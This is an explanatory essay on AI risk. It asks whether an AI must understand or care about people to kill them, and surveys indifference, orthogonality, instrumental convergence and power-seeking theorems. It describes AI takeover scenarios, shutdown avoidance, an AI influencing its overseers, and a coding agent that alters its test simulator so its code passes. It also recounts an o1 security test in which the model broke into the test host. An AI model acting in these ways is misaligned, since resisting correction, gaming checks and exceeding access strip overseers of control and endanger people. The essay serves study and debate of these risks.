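# Whether an AI must understand or care about its creators to pose a lethal threat to them

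## What does it mean for an AI to understand people, or to care about them?

The claim that an artificial intelligence (AI) could kill people without hating them is central to the debate about AI risk. It conflicts with two assumptions that most people make without noticing. The first is that a machine that kills us must hate us. The second is that a machine clever enough to defeat humanity would also be clever enough to see what people want and that it should not hurt them. Anyone who accepts both can stop worrying, unless somebody has deliberately built hatred into a machine, because a stupid machine would be too weak to do much harm and a clever one would be good.

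Both inferences work tolerably well for human beings. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2006), a theorist of AI risk, explains why people find them compelling in the essay *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*. While humans evolved, the only powerful intelligences people met were other people, so they came to predict other minds by imagining themselves in the other's place. The habit persists even in people who reject it. Yudkowsky cites an experiment by Barrett and Keil (1996), whose subjects professed that God can be in many places and attend to many things at once. But when they retold or answered questions about stories in which God, for example, saves people from drowning, they described a God who was in one place and did one thing at a time. Another group heard the same stories about Uncomp, a superintelligent computer with sensors covering every square centimetre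 of the earth, and made the same mistake, though less often.

That experiment concerned location and attention, and Barrett and Keil did not ask what people assume about a computer's motives. Calling an inference anthropomorphic also doesn't refute it. Some philosophers defend the inference from intelligence to kindness, including Steve Petersen in *Superintelligence as superethical* (2016). But "understand" and "care" each have several meanings, and much of the two inferences' appeal comes from confusing those meanings.

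### Three kinds of understanding

A con artist who courts a rich widow for her savings has to predict which story she will believe, when she will telephone her son, and how large a request will make her balk. This is predictive understanding, the ability to forecast what people will do. He probably also knows what she longs for and what she would be ashamed of. This is understanding of wishes, the knowledge of what people want, intend or value. He may lack felt understanding, a grasp of another's experience that comes from having something like it oneself, so her misery at losing the money may not hurt him at all.

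A chess engine lacks even the con artist's understanding of people. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI risk, writes in *The Problem* (2025) that the leading engine, Stockfish, anticipates obstacles, changes its plans when an opponent interferes with them, and plays brilliant feints. Stockfish beats human players without representing anything outside the game, such as why they play chess or whether they would rather be at home.

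Studies of people suggest that someone can have one such ability and lack another, though psychologists divide these abilities a little differently. They call the ability to infer other people's mental states *theory of mind*. *Autistic traits and positive psychotic experiences modulate the association of psychopathic tendencies* explains that psychologists distinguish inferring someone's thoughts and intentions from recognising that person's emotions, and both from feeling what the person feels. Patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain, did badly on tasks that required them to grasp another person's emotional state, but could still work out what others thought and intended.

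The evidence from humans supports a distinction between reading other people and sharing their feelings, but gives much less support to the idea of a type of person who has one ability in full and lacks the other entirely. Psychopathy is the usual example of such a person, because a common theory holds that psychopathic people read others normally but do not share their feelings, which would explain how they can charm and manipulate. However, *Understanding empathy deficits and emotion dysregulation in psychopathy* reports that two recent meta-analyses found significant deficits in both abilities, with only a slightly larger deficit in sharing feelings. *The relationship between psychopathy and autism* reports that some researchers have proposed the reverse pattern for autistic people, who on this account share feelings but have trouble reading them.

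The kinds of understanding can be more separate in machines than in people. People mostly predict what others will do by working out what they want. A program that forecasts electricity demand can predict when millions of people will put the kettle on without containing any information about wanting tea. The claim that "an AI too limited to understand us is too weak to hurt us" therefore has at least three meanings, depending on the kind of understanding. It is somewhat plausible if it concerns prediction, because a machine that could not predict people at all would have trouble outmanoeuvring them. It is far less plausible if it concerns felt understanding, since con artists can deceive people without it.

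### Malice, indifference and care

Care can be defined without mentioning feelings. Suppose that a system ranks possible outcomes by a score

U = G + w × H

where H measures how well people fare (or simply how many of them survive), G stands for everything else the system pursues, and w is the weight on people. With a negative w the system is malicious: other things equal, it selects outcomes that are worse for people. With w at zero it is indifferent, and with a positive w it cares. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, uses the word in both directions in a comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, a post by MIRI's Nate Soares. An AI might care about humanity, he writes, by "either wanting them to survive, or wanting them to die". The formula also makes room for degrees. A system could place a very small positive weight on people and a very large one on something else.

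Someone who is indifferent in this sense can still pay close attention to people. A con artist may remember a widow's birthday and drive her to the doctor because this helps him get her money, and stop once it no longer helps. In the same way, an indifferent AI might study people closely, serve them well for years, or kill them deliberately, and in each case H would matter only through its effect on G. A deliberate killing would therefore not prove malice. *The Top Myths About Advanced AI*, published by the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, illustrates this with ants. People do not generally hate ants, but they will still flood an anthill that is on the site of a planned hydroelectric dam.

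None of the three attitudes requires consciousness. The Future of Life Institute observes that it makes no difference to a pedestrian whether the driverless car that hits her is conscious. A heat-seeking missile has a goal in the only sense that matters to the person it is chasing. Nobody considers the chess engine Stockfish cruel, although it never goes easy on an opponent out of mercy.

One can fairly say that, in ordinary English, care without feeling is not care. Whether AI systems have feelings is a serious question, but it is separate from whether they will kill anyone. Yudkowsky makes a parallel point about intelligence in the post *Optimization* (2008), where he writes that you can call the AI mechanical and "not really intelligent", but if its actions wipe out humanity, "you are still dead". He and Soares have since also warned against the opposite mistake to anthropomorphism. *Anthropomorphism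 and Mechanomorphism*, a companion text to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), describes how people who thought of computers as mere machines confidently declared that computers could never draw pictures humans would find beautiful. The thought that a machine cannot really have goals, and so cannot threaten anyone, looks like the same mistake.

The formula is a simplification, because nobody types a value of w into a modern AI system. Developers train a neural network until it behaves as they want. MIRI describes such systems as "grown, not designed", and no line of code shows how much weight a system gives people. Observers have to infer this from its behaviour, which is hard because an indifferent system can act exactly like a caring one as long as kindness serves its goals.

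### Goals, optimisers and superintelligence

An *optimiser* is a system that selects actions because they score well on some goal, whether or not it has feelings or awareness. The practical test is whether the goal helps an observer predict what will happen. Someone playing against Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, could not foresee its moves but could foresee that it would win. *Optimization* also proposes measuring the strength of such a process in bits, as log₂(1/f), where f is the fraction of possible outcomes that rank at least as high as the one achieved. A score of 20 bits means that only about one in a million possible outcomes would rank as high. A reader objected beneath the post that any behaviour counts as optimising something if the preferences can be chosen afterwards. Yudkowsky replied that ascribing preferences is worthwhile only when it yields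 predictions in advance, which is a sensible restriction when ascribing goals to AI.

Yudkowsky's own term, "optimization process", is broader and includes natural selection, which produces intricate machinery without a mind. He writes that natural selection "isn't friendly, nor does it hate you, nor will it leave you ...".

A *final goal* is one a system pursues for its own sake, and an *instrumental goal* is one it pursues because doing so helps it achieve a final goal. For the con artist, the money may itself be an instrumental goal, a means to a comfortable old age. The philosopher Nick Bostrom cautions in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) against picturing instrumental goals as urges. People file their tax returns to avoid trouble, without feeling a drive to do it.

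*Superintelligence* here means an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Some authors require more, such as MIRI, which says the AI must surpass humans in all capacities, "including economic, scientific, and military ones". That makes the danger of a superintelligence partly a matter of definition.

The *orthogonality thesis* is the claim that nearly any level of intelligence could be combined with nearly any final goal. Bostrom, who named the thesis, uses "intelligence" to mean "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". He allows exceptions, such as a system too simple to hold a complicated goal. The *instrumental convergence thesis* is the claim that agents with very different final goals would find the same means useful, such as acquiring resources and continuing to operate. An agent that places no final value on its own survival may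 still have reason to survive, because it can do more for its goal while it exists.

Neither thesis implies that an AI will kill anyone. Orthogonality concerns which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not which ones developers are likely to build. Yudkowsky calls it the Fallacy of the Giant Cheesecake to assume that an AI will do something because it could, as in the argument that because a superintelligence could bake cheesecakes the size of cities, the future will be full of them. His examples include optimists who expect AI to save millions of lives and pessimists who expect it to wipe out humanity, in both cases because it could.

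### Yudkowsky's sentence

The best-known statement of the indifference claim comes from the same essay, where Yudkowsky wrote, "The AI does not hate you, nor does it love you ..." Many people omit the word "out" when they quote it. Soares does so in *But why would the AI kill us?*, as does the computer scientist Scott Aaronson in his *Book Review* of Tom Chivers's *The AI Does Not Hate You*, a book named after the sentence. The date given for the essay also varies. Yudkowsky's draft is dated 31 August 2006, but Oxford University Press published the essay in 2008, in the collection *Global Catastrophic Risks* (pages 308 to 345).

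In context, Yudkowsky's sentence is about an AI that has already acquired molecular nanotechnology, machinery that builds things atom by atom, and can use it to rearrange all the matter in the solar system. He presents his account of how it would get there as speculation. He argues that once an AI has such power, ignoring what the rearrangement does to living things is enough to kill people. The sentence alone does not show that an AI will get such power, or that a weaker one would be as dangerous.

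Later versions have dropped the nanotechnology. Yudkowsky gave the economist Bryan Caplan a list of claims in which the AI's goal is to make paperclips and leaving people alive is an opportunity cost. In his point-by-point reply, Caplan agreed at least that AIs are not "automatically nice". Soares said on the podcast Clearer Thinking in 2025 that if AIs do not care about people at all and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect".

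### Some deaths, mass death and extinction

"Lethal threat" can mean that an AI kills some people, as a driverless car or an autonomous weapon might. It can also mean mass death, in which millions or billions die but others survive to rebuild, or human extinction. Two related terms are easy to confuse with extinction. An *existential catastrophe*, in the definition Yudkowsky takes from Bostrom, permanently ends intelligent life that began on Earth or destroys part of its potential, so humanity could survive one. In an *AI takeover*, AI systems seize effectively all power against their developers' intentions, which could kill anywhere from hardly anyone to everyone.

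How much understanding or care matters may depend on the scale of the threat. A car can run somebody over without understanding what people want. To kill billions, a system would probably have to get past people who were trying to stop it, and predicting them would help. An AI's motive to kill may also depend on how powerful it is. In his comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano writes that killing most people might be the easiest way for an AI to win a conflict with humanity, but he finds this most plausible for a weak AI. A very powerful one could make itself safe from human interference for a tiny fraction of its resources, so it might have less need to kill everyone in self-defence, even though it would be more able to.

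## Why would an AI that is indifferent to people kill them?

A very powerful AI might have little need to kill people in self-defence, but it could still kill them by taking the resources they need to live. The argument for expecting this has three premises: the AI's goal gives no weight to human welfare; people and the AI's project draw on the same limited supply of matter, energy and space; and the AI carries out whichever plan best achieves its goal. The argument does not require the AI to decide that people should die.

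### Dividing 100 units

Suppose that an AI controls 100 units of energy and that people need 10 of them to stay alive. The AI scores one point for each unit it uses to make paperclips and none for keeping people alive. It scores 90 if it leaves people their 10 units and 100 if it uses everything, so it uses everything and people die.

The AI would make the same choice if it were computing digits of pi or building telescopes instead of making paperclips, because it could do more with 100 units of energy than with 90. The choice is also the same with diminishing returns. If the score is the square root of the energy used, sparing people scores 9.49 and using everything scores 10. Hatred would not change the outcome either. In the paperclip case, if w, the weight on people's survival, is −5, sparing them scores 85 and using everything scores 100. Only a positive weight could reverse the choice,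 and in the paperclip case it would have to exceed 10.

The example assumes that more energy always helps. An AI that wanted exactly 50 paperclips, and had no interest in making extra sure of them, would gain nothing from the last 10 units. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, distinguish open-ended goals such as "maximize pleasure", which have no limits in time or space, from closed-ended ones such as "have fun tonight". The example also assumes that the AI gains more energy than it uses to seize it. If people fought back and the AI used 12 units to beat them, it would end up with 88, fewer than the 90 it would have had by leaving them alone. Finally, the example assumes that people are worth less to the project than what they consume. That is not yet true of any AI system, since people still build and maintain the machines that AI runs on.

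### Fuel, habitat and rivals

In *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), Soares describes three ways an indifferent AI could kill people. It might burn living things as fuel, destroy the human habitat as a side effect of other activity, or kill people because they could build a rival AI.

The argument that an AI might burn living things for fuel is the closest to Yudkowsky's line about atoms. Soares recalls that burning the biosphere would yield about ten times as much energy per square metre as sunlight delivers in a day, though he has not redone the calculation for years. An AI might want that energy early on, because a faster start would let its probes reach more galaxies before the expansion of the universe carries those galaxies out of range. But the gain is only about ten days' worth of sunlight, and the AI could collect it only once. Whether it would burn the biosphere depends on how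 much effort it would need to overcome resistance.

Losing their habitat is a more serious danger to people, because it could happen even if the AI had no use for anything in their bodies. Soares gives the example of a Dyson sphere, a shell of solar collectors around the Sun, which would leave the Earth to freeze. MIRI describes a scenario on Earth, in which self-replicating machines multiply so fast that their heat and waste make the planet uninhabitable within a few months.

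Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research is more optimistic than Soares. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), he puts the chance of human extinction after an AI takeover at only about 25%, because he expects that the AIs would probably have some reason to keep people alive. But he agrees that if they had effectively all the power and no such reason, everyone would die, probably as a by-product of industrial expansion.

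The habitat could also disappear without any single AI planning it. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes a scenario in which robots gradually become the world's main producers and consumers. Covering farmland with solar panels becomes more profitable than growing crops on it, and pollution that does not harm machines builds up. Within a few years of the end of farming, most of the remaining people have starved because they can no longer outbid machines for land, although nobody set out to exterminate humanity. The scenario is not a forecast, and it relies on some bold political assumptions, including that many countries give robots legal rights.

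Even in that story, some people turn to violence and the machines kill them. John Clark Levin, a writer on AI who responded to Greenblatt's estimates in 2026, thinks such resistance makes purely accidental extinction unlikely. He argues that people who saw that the oceans were about to boil would fight, and would either defeat the AI or become a threat it had reason to exterminate. The deaths could all be incidental only if the AI disempowered everyone almost at once.

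An indifferent AI would have a reason to kill people on purpose, because a civilisation that has just built one superintelligence can build a rival with different goals. Soares thinks that an AI would find it easier to kill people than to make all its infrastructure robust against whatever they built next. This argument is less convincing for a very powerful AI, which could confiscate the computer chips and leave the people alive. But an indifferent AI would choose whichever option was easier, and it would have to keep confiscating chips for as long as there were people.

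### Why a large universe does not help

A common objection is that an AI could mine the asteroids and leave us alone. The Earth is a tiny part of the solar system, which contains far more energy and matter than people will ever use.

An AI that is indifferent to people could kill them by surrounding the Sun with solar collectors (a Dyson sphere) and blocking the light that reaches the Earth. Leaving a gap for the Earth would take only about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the AI's sunlight, but in MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024), Yudkowsky argues that this is no reason to expect it to leave one. He compares it to asking Bernard Arnault, the French billionaire, for $77 of his $170 billion, which Arnault could easily afford but wouldn't be expected to pay.

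The same point holds if the total in the 100-unit example rises to 22 billion and people still need 10, a fraction roughly equal to the Earth's share of sunlight. Using everything still scores 10 points more than sparing people, and an AI that puts zero weight on them will not give up even one point. As Soares points out, the AI can use both the Earth and the asteroids, so it doesn't have to choose between them. An indifferent AI would leave the Earth alone only if it would lose more than it gained by taking it.

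Taking resources from space could also endanger people, contrary to the objection. *On Eating the Sun* (2025) points out that the Sun contains the vast majority of the mass within four light-years. An AI that outgrew the Earth and wanted far more resources would find most of the nearby supply in the Sun, which people need to survive.

Yudkowsky's reply assumes that the AI wants nearly everything it can get and wouldn't settle for a few gigawatts. His simplest argument for this is that if OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with one solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would call it a failure and build another. He also argues that training AI systems on hard problems makes them persistent. His evidence is a security test in which OpenAI's o1 model had to break into a computer that had failed to start because of a fault in the test. The model found a way into the system running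 the test and started a new copy of the target with a command that printed the answer.

That is persistence at an assigned task, which is much less than wanting the Sun's entire output. The argument about companies is stronger. Many AIs with modest goals would not protect people if one with expansive goals could take the sunlight and the others did not stop it.

In a large universe, sparing people takes a smaller share of the available resources, which matters if an AI cares about them slightly. But MIRI points out in its piece that an AI that cared would not need a large universe to spare people. At 100 watts each, eight billion human bodies run on 800 gigawatts, a small fraction of the sunlight that falls on the Earth.

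### How a well-meant goal can leave people out

All of this assumes that the AI is indifferent. After critics objected to his post, Soares added a line at the top saying it was about an AI "truly indifferent to humanity". He also told them that concluding we will probably all die requires a further argument that AIs are unlikely to care about us at all.

Developers who care about people could still produce an AI that doesn't, by leaving something out of its objective. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proved a result about such omissions in a simple model. A person cares about L features of the world, such as health, leisure and clean air, and is better off with more of any of them. A robot's objective includes only J of these features, where J is smaller than L. Each feature k has a floor, bₖ, below which it cannot fall. The possible states s of the world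 are those where C(s) ≤ 0, and C rises with every feature, so more of one leaves less room for the rest. The robot keeps changing the world until its objective is as high as it can go.

If the world settles into a final state, every feature that the robot's objective omits ends up at its lowest possible level. Suppose the robot settled on a state in which clean air, which its objective omits, was still above that level. Giving up a little clean air would let it increase something the objective includes. Its score would rise, so the state it had settled on was not the best one it could reach.

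This is the example of the 100 units with many human needs instead of one. The proof does not involve power or self-preservation, and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung cite the result as an argument for catastrophic risk that does not rely on instrumental convergence.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a website that recommends content. Its designer values advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being equally. The squares of the four quantities can total at most 100, so the designer's best outcome is 5 of each, for a total of 20. If the algorithm's objective counts only revenue and engagement, and no quantity can fall below zero, the algorithm will end up with about 7.1 of each and none of the other two, for a total of 14.1. In their simulation, the designer gains at first, because the algorithm starts from an unoptimised ranking, but later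 loses more than was gained. This happens whichever two features the objective includes.

A total of 14.1 is disappointing but not catastrophic, and a feature can reach its floor without terrible results. The paper's main theorem shows that the person's well-being is certain to fall below a given level if some omitted feature has a low enough floor and the possible states at or above that level form a compact set. Loosely, this second condition means that pushing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. Steadily diminishing returns are enough to guarantee it, given some technical conditions. If the omitted feature is human survival, it reaches its floor when everyone is dead.

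Some of the model's conditions could easily fail in reality. The things people value don't always compete with an AI's goal. An AI that ran a factory and depended on its workers would have reason to keep them healthy, even if its only objective were output. The people in the model also can change the world only through the robot, so they cannot resist it.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the person can benefit if they can replace the robot's objective or switch the robot off at regular intervals. For this to work, the robot must not destroy resources needlessly, each new objective must cover the features that currently matter most, and the world must not change faster than the person can react. The robot must also not interfere with these corrections. This last condition is hard to meet when a correction would make the robot score worse on its present objective. Another solution is to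 make the robot hold constant every feature that its objective omits, but its designers would then have to protect many things they had failed to specify.

The hardest condition to believe is that the AI's goal leaves out human survival. Developers are unlikely to forget that people want to stay alive, and AI systems learn from a huge amount of human writing that makes this clear. But the theorem applies to the goal the AI actually pursues, and developers cannot simply look inside a trained network to check what that goal includes.

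An objective might also mention everything that matters but get some of it wrong. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives the example of a coding agent that manages an electricity grid. Its objective rewards it for fewer outages and for passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that its code still passes. The grid now looks more reliable but is at serious risk of a catastrophic blackout.

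Marklund and colleagues argue that this problem gets worse as AI becomes more capable. A robot with an untrained neural network will probably just fall over. A superintelligent robot with a randomly chosen objective would do everything it could to achieve it and might rearrange the world into something unrecognisable. They call an outcome catastrophic if it falls below a threshold set between these two cases. An AI that wanted the exact opposite of what people want could cause an even worse outcome, but a catastrophe in their sense does not require one.

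Their main theorem concerns how much an objective must contain to be safe when a highly capable AI pursues it. In simplified form, it states that

I ≥ D / p

where I is the number of bits of information that the objective carries about what people want. D grows with the number of bits needed to pick out one safe outcome, and p is the best chance that a capable AI would have of bringing about any particular outcome. If an outcome is a complete record of everything the AI will observe, p is tiny and I must be enormous. For a coding agent, they suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes, and that the designer might have to specify millions or billions of them to be reasonably sure that one was achievable.

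However, the theorem assumes that learning how good one outcome is tells the AI nothing about any other. This is implausible for human survival, since futures in which everyone dies are bad for much the same reason. Marklund and colleagues also prove a version in which outcomes fall into groups of equal value. They assume that similar outcomes tend to be achievable or unachievable together, and argue that p would therefore probably remain tiny. But a capable AI could almost always achieve some outcome in a group as broad as "people are still alive", so p for that group would be close to 1 and the designer would no longer need millions of alternatives.

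The result also applies only to an AI that fully optimises a fixed objective. Marklund and colleagues note that developers often stop training early and deploy a system that no longer learns, and that such a system does not explicitly optimise a fixed objective. They also prove that an AI whose objective contains very little information about human preferences can still produce better results than no AI at all, if it is weak enough.

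## Would an AI with an arbitrary goal really seek power and resources?

An AI that is indifferent to people endangers them only if its plans require a lot of energy and space, or protection from human interference. The instrumental convergence thesis is the main reason to expect such plans whatever the AI's goal, even though many goals seem to require neither resources nor protection.

### A robot that only wants to play chess

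The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, argued for the thesis with the example of a robot whose only goal is to play good chess. The robot has a reason to prevent anyone from turning it off, because it would then play no more chess. More computing power would improve its play, so it has a reason to break into other machines and copy itself onto them. It also has a reason to keep its goal as it is, since, as Omohundro points out in *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), it would play less chess if someone changed the goal to include checkers. Programmers don't have to build in any of these behaviours. Omohundro calls them drives, meaning "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted", so he does not think they are inevitable.

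Bostrom lists five goals that would help almost any agent: survival, keeping its final goals, better reasoning, better technology and more resources. He thinks a software agent has more reason to keep its goals than to survive, because a program that can copy itself loses little if one copy stops while others pursue the same goal. Resources stay useful long after an agent has met its basic needs. Even a superintelligence that cared only about its home planet could use matter from elsewhere to build defences around that planet.

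Bostrom allows for exceptions. An agent might adopt a new goal so that others will trust it to keep a bargain. Intelligence can take more resources to maintain than its benefits justify, as it does for the sea squirt, which digests part of its brain once it has found a rock to settle on. An agent whose rivals already hold all the resources within reach may gain nothing by expanding. But he warns that an AI that cooperates with people only because doing so serves its goals would turn on them once destroying them served those goals better.

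### Four end states

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) turned part of this argument into a theorem. In a slightly simplified version of the paper's toy environment, an agent stands at a junction. One path leads to permanent shutdown, and the others lead to three places where the agent can stay for good. The agent cares only about where it ends up, and each of the four end states has a value drawn independently at random from the same distribution.

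Shutdown and its three alternatives are equally likely to have the highest value, so avoiding shutdown is best three times in four. With n alternatives, avoiding shutdown is best n/(n + 1) of the time.

The result holds even if the values are not drawn at random. There are 24 ways to assign any four different values, such as 10, 6, 3 and 0, to the four end states, and shutdown gets the highest value in only six. Turner and colleagues proved that avoiding shutdown is best for at least half of such rearrangements, whatever the starting values. Turner and Tadepalli raised this to three quarters in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022). They suggest that in the video game Pac-Man, where staying alive keeps thousands of end states within reach, perhaps one goal in a million would make dying at once the best choice.

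In this theory, an agent's power in a given position is roughly the best score it could reach from there, averaged over many possible goals. If each end state's value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, that average is 1/2 for an agent with one end state available, 2/3 with a choice of two, and 3/4 with a choice of three. Power in this sense means having options, which need not include control over anyone.

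The theorem applies to agents that always follow an optimal policy in a finite world whose current state they can fully observe. It also treats every rearrangement of values as equally likely. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that even superhuman learned policies are rarely optimal and that designers try to specify good goals. They only conjecture that optimal agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others.

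Turner later became much more critical. In a 2023 note on *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, a blog post about the early result, he called it correct in its narrow technical claims but "practically irrelevant to alignment". He objected that it gives an unrealistic picture of what rewards do in training, where they shape a neural network but need not become its goal.

### Why the ability to choose later matters

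In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow also assigns an AI random desires but reaches a much weaker conclusion. He proves that in any one-off choice between two actions, random desires are equally likely to favour either one.

The example of the four end states shows how both results can be true. Suppose that an agent that avoids shutdown ends up in one of the other three end states at random. It must then compare the value of shutdown with the average value of the other three. If the distribution is symmetric, as Gallow assumes, each is equally likely to be higher, so avoiding shutdown is best only half the time. The figure rises to three quarters only if the agent can choose its favourite later.

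Gallow finds biases towards actions that leave more choices for later, keep the agent's desires intact, and leave less to chance. These biases can be modest. In one example, an agent has three actions whose outcomes differ in how uncertain they are, and it picks them about 38%, 33% and 29% of the time. He finds no general bias towards survival, resources or better reasoning. An agent that improves its own reasoning does not know what it will choose afterwards, so the improvement may leave more to chance.

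He also distinguishes what is useful to have from what is rational to pursue. Being a billionaire might help him achieve his ends, but he won't try to become one, because the attempt would take too much time and probably fail. Similarly, an AI that wanted only to bring someone milk as soon as possible would have no reason to develop advanced technology first, since that would delay the milk.

Gallow's random desires are very unlike the goals that anyone would train an AI to have. He assumes that how much an AI likes one possible world indicates nothing about how much it likes any other. But an AI that wants paperclips wants them in every world, and energy will help it make them in most worlds. Patterns like this in realistic goals can make resources more widely useful than his results suggest.

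The three-in-four figure also depends on the agent's goals having no pattern. If the agent does not care which of the three places it stays in, for example, it is comparing only two values, and avoiding shutdown is best only half the time. The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, uses a similar point against the theorem. He imagines replacing shutdown with Dreamland, a huge network of states where an AI harmlessly counts sheep and which it can never leave. Because Dreamland contains so many states, the theorem implies that most goals favour entering it.

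Thorstad says that defenders of the theorem could accept this, but then developers would have an easy way to make AI safe. Or they could reply that a sophisticated AI would see all the sheep-counting states as much the same. The second answer is more plausible, but it means that the number of states is a poor guide to what a real AI would choose. The case for instrumental convergence then has to rest on what particular kinds of goals require, as it did for the chess robot.

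### When power is worth the risk

Christian Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the thesis that an AI with an arbitrary goal would seek power, but doubts that it always helps to predict behaviour. On his account, an agent gains power when it can bring about a wider range of probabilities for different outcomes. If one position offers everything another does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose the first. If the first position extends the range in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it.

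An agent that survives can usually get whatever would have happened without it by doing nothing. Tarsney thinks this roughly supports the claim that an AI with an arbitrary goal would tend to seek survival. Gallow finds no bias toward survival, partly because his framework also includes agents that care whether they are idle or destroyed.

Most real choices involve trade-offs, which may make it impossible to say which option gives an agent more power. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any one of them, leaving the others equally likely. In another, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the others. An agent that is happy with all but one of the outcomes prefers the first position, where it is certain to be satisfied, to the second, where it has a 1/6 chance of being disappointed. An agent that likes only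 one outcome prefers the second position, because its chance of getting that outcome is 1/2 instead of 1/3. Nobody could predict which position an agent would choose without knowing something about its goals.

Near-absolute power is different, because it lets an agent bring about almost any outcome it likes. This would tempt almost any agent that maximises expected utility, but how much depends on the agent's present prospects. If success is worth 1, failure is worth 0 and those prospects are worth u, the agent will try when its chance of success is greater than u. With a 40% chance, for example, it would try if its prospects were worth 0.3 but not if they were worth 0.9.

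The thesis therefore predicts most about an AI that has a good chance of taking over the world, and much less about one among many of similar strength, for which seeking power is risky and closes off other options. Tarsney also notes that one agent's power need not come at another's expense. If several friends order a pizza and each would happily accept any other's suggestion, all of them have complete power over the toppings. But if people and an AI wanted the same land, one side's power over it would come at the other's expense.

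### From useful power to catastrophe

Thorstad accepts that power is useful for many goals, but he says an argument for catastrophe must show something much stronger, that a wide range of AIs would pursue power so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. He says money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare.

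He also objects to inferring anything about an AI from the ways its values could be rearranged. Suppose a man values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber, but that does not mean he was lucky to turn out honest. Adding blackmail and murder to his options creates many more rearrangements that favour crime without making him any more likely to commit a crime. Similarly, developers do not choose an AI's values at random, and a capable AI may learn good values from imperfect training.

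This is a strong objection to treating the theorem as a forecast of what companies will build, but a weaker one to the claim that an *indifferent* AI would be dangerous. Thorstad doesn't rob the bank because he cares about other people and the law. An indifferent AI would have no such reason to refrain, so only the practical drawbacks and the risk of failure would hold it back. Thorstad would reply that somebody must show that developers will deploy AIs this badly misaligned. An AI that cared slightly too much about whether people drank green tea would also be misaligned, but it would not cause a catastrophe.

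In *The Veto Variable*, Aaron Kingsley Clark (2026) defends a narrower version of the thesis that does not depend on random goals. People can shut an AI down or change its goal, which lowers how much the AI can expect to achieve if it treats its goal as settled and sees no benefit in being corrected. Suppose finishing a project is worth 100 to the AI, and there is a 5% chance that people will stop it and it will get nothing. Its expected score is 95, so it would gain 5 by eliminating that chance. It would do so if the effort took 2 off its score, but would put up with human control if the effort took off 8.

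Clark concedes to Gallow that "direction without magnitude yields an incentive, not a prediction". If the AI has no practical way to weaken human control, he calls the result a regret. If it does have one, the easiest method might be to make itself indispensable or influence its overseers rather than kill anyone. He adds that an AI whose goal was human welfare would have no reason to exterminate people, but might still gain by managing the few who could override it. The incentive to weaken human control can disappear if an AI is unsure of its goal, because it may then want people to correct it.

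Gallow warns that a more capable AI doesn't necessarily have less to lose by defying people, because what it has to lose depends on what it wants. An AI that cared about people would still not want to harm them, however easy it became. But an indifferent AI would have only practical reasons not to harm them, and greater capability can weaken those reasons. Clark's incentive is therefore most dangerous in an AI that is both indifferent and powerful.

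Some philosophers also dispute that an AI would protect its goals. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a colleague argue that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. This matters less for safety than for what counts as rational, because an AI that ranked possible futures by its present goal would still give a low rank to those in which developers had replaced that goal, and might act to prevent them.

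### Many values instead of one goal

Francis Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, rejects the idea of an AI that maximises a single score. Someone buying a product may consider its price, safety, looks, reliability and sustainability, but has no formula for weighing them against each other. Heylighen cites the cyberneticist Ross Ashby's view that pursuing a goal in the real world means keeping many connected variables within acceptable limits. The possible combinations multiply so fast that no computer could evaluate them all, so Heylighen concludes that a realistic utility function is physically impossible to compute and that this rules out the convergence scenario.

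He also argues that large language models lack the drives behind the usual stories of AI takeover. Living things must constantly maintain themselves or die, and evolution has given them an urge to survive. Language models produce text for others, and their goals come from their users' prompts.

But the chess robot had no urge to survive either. It avoided shutdown only because shutdown would end the chess, and a goal from a prompt could give an AI the same reason until it finishes the task. The AI doesn't need a complete utility function to see this. A person with many conflicting values and no formula for combining them can still see that she can't finish her novel if she dies.

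Heylighen's objection is stronger against the claim that an AI would expand without limit. An AI that only had to keep certain variables within limits would resemble the AI whose goal was exactly 50 paperclips, and might have little use for the energy that people need to live. This would be reassuring if the limits were easy to meet, or if human welfare were one of the variables, in which case the AI would not be indifferent to people.

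### What AI systems do

Researchers have proved results about idealised agents and measured incentives to seek power in small simulated grid worlds. Clark reports that Krakovna and Kramar (2023) extended the mathematical argument to agents that learn their goals in training, but without an experiment. Clark writes that whether leading AI systems internally represent shutdown as undesirable "is an open empirical question".

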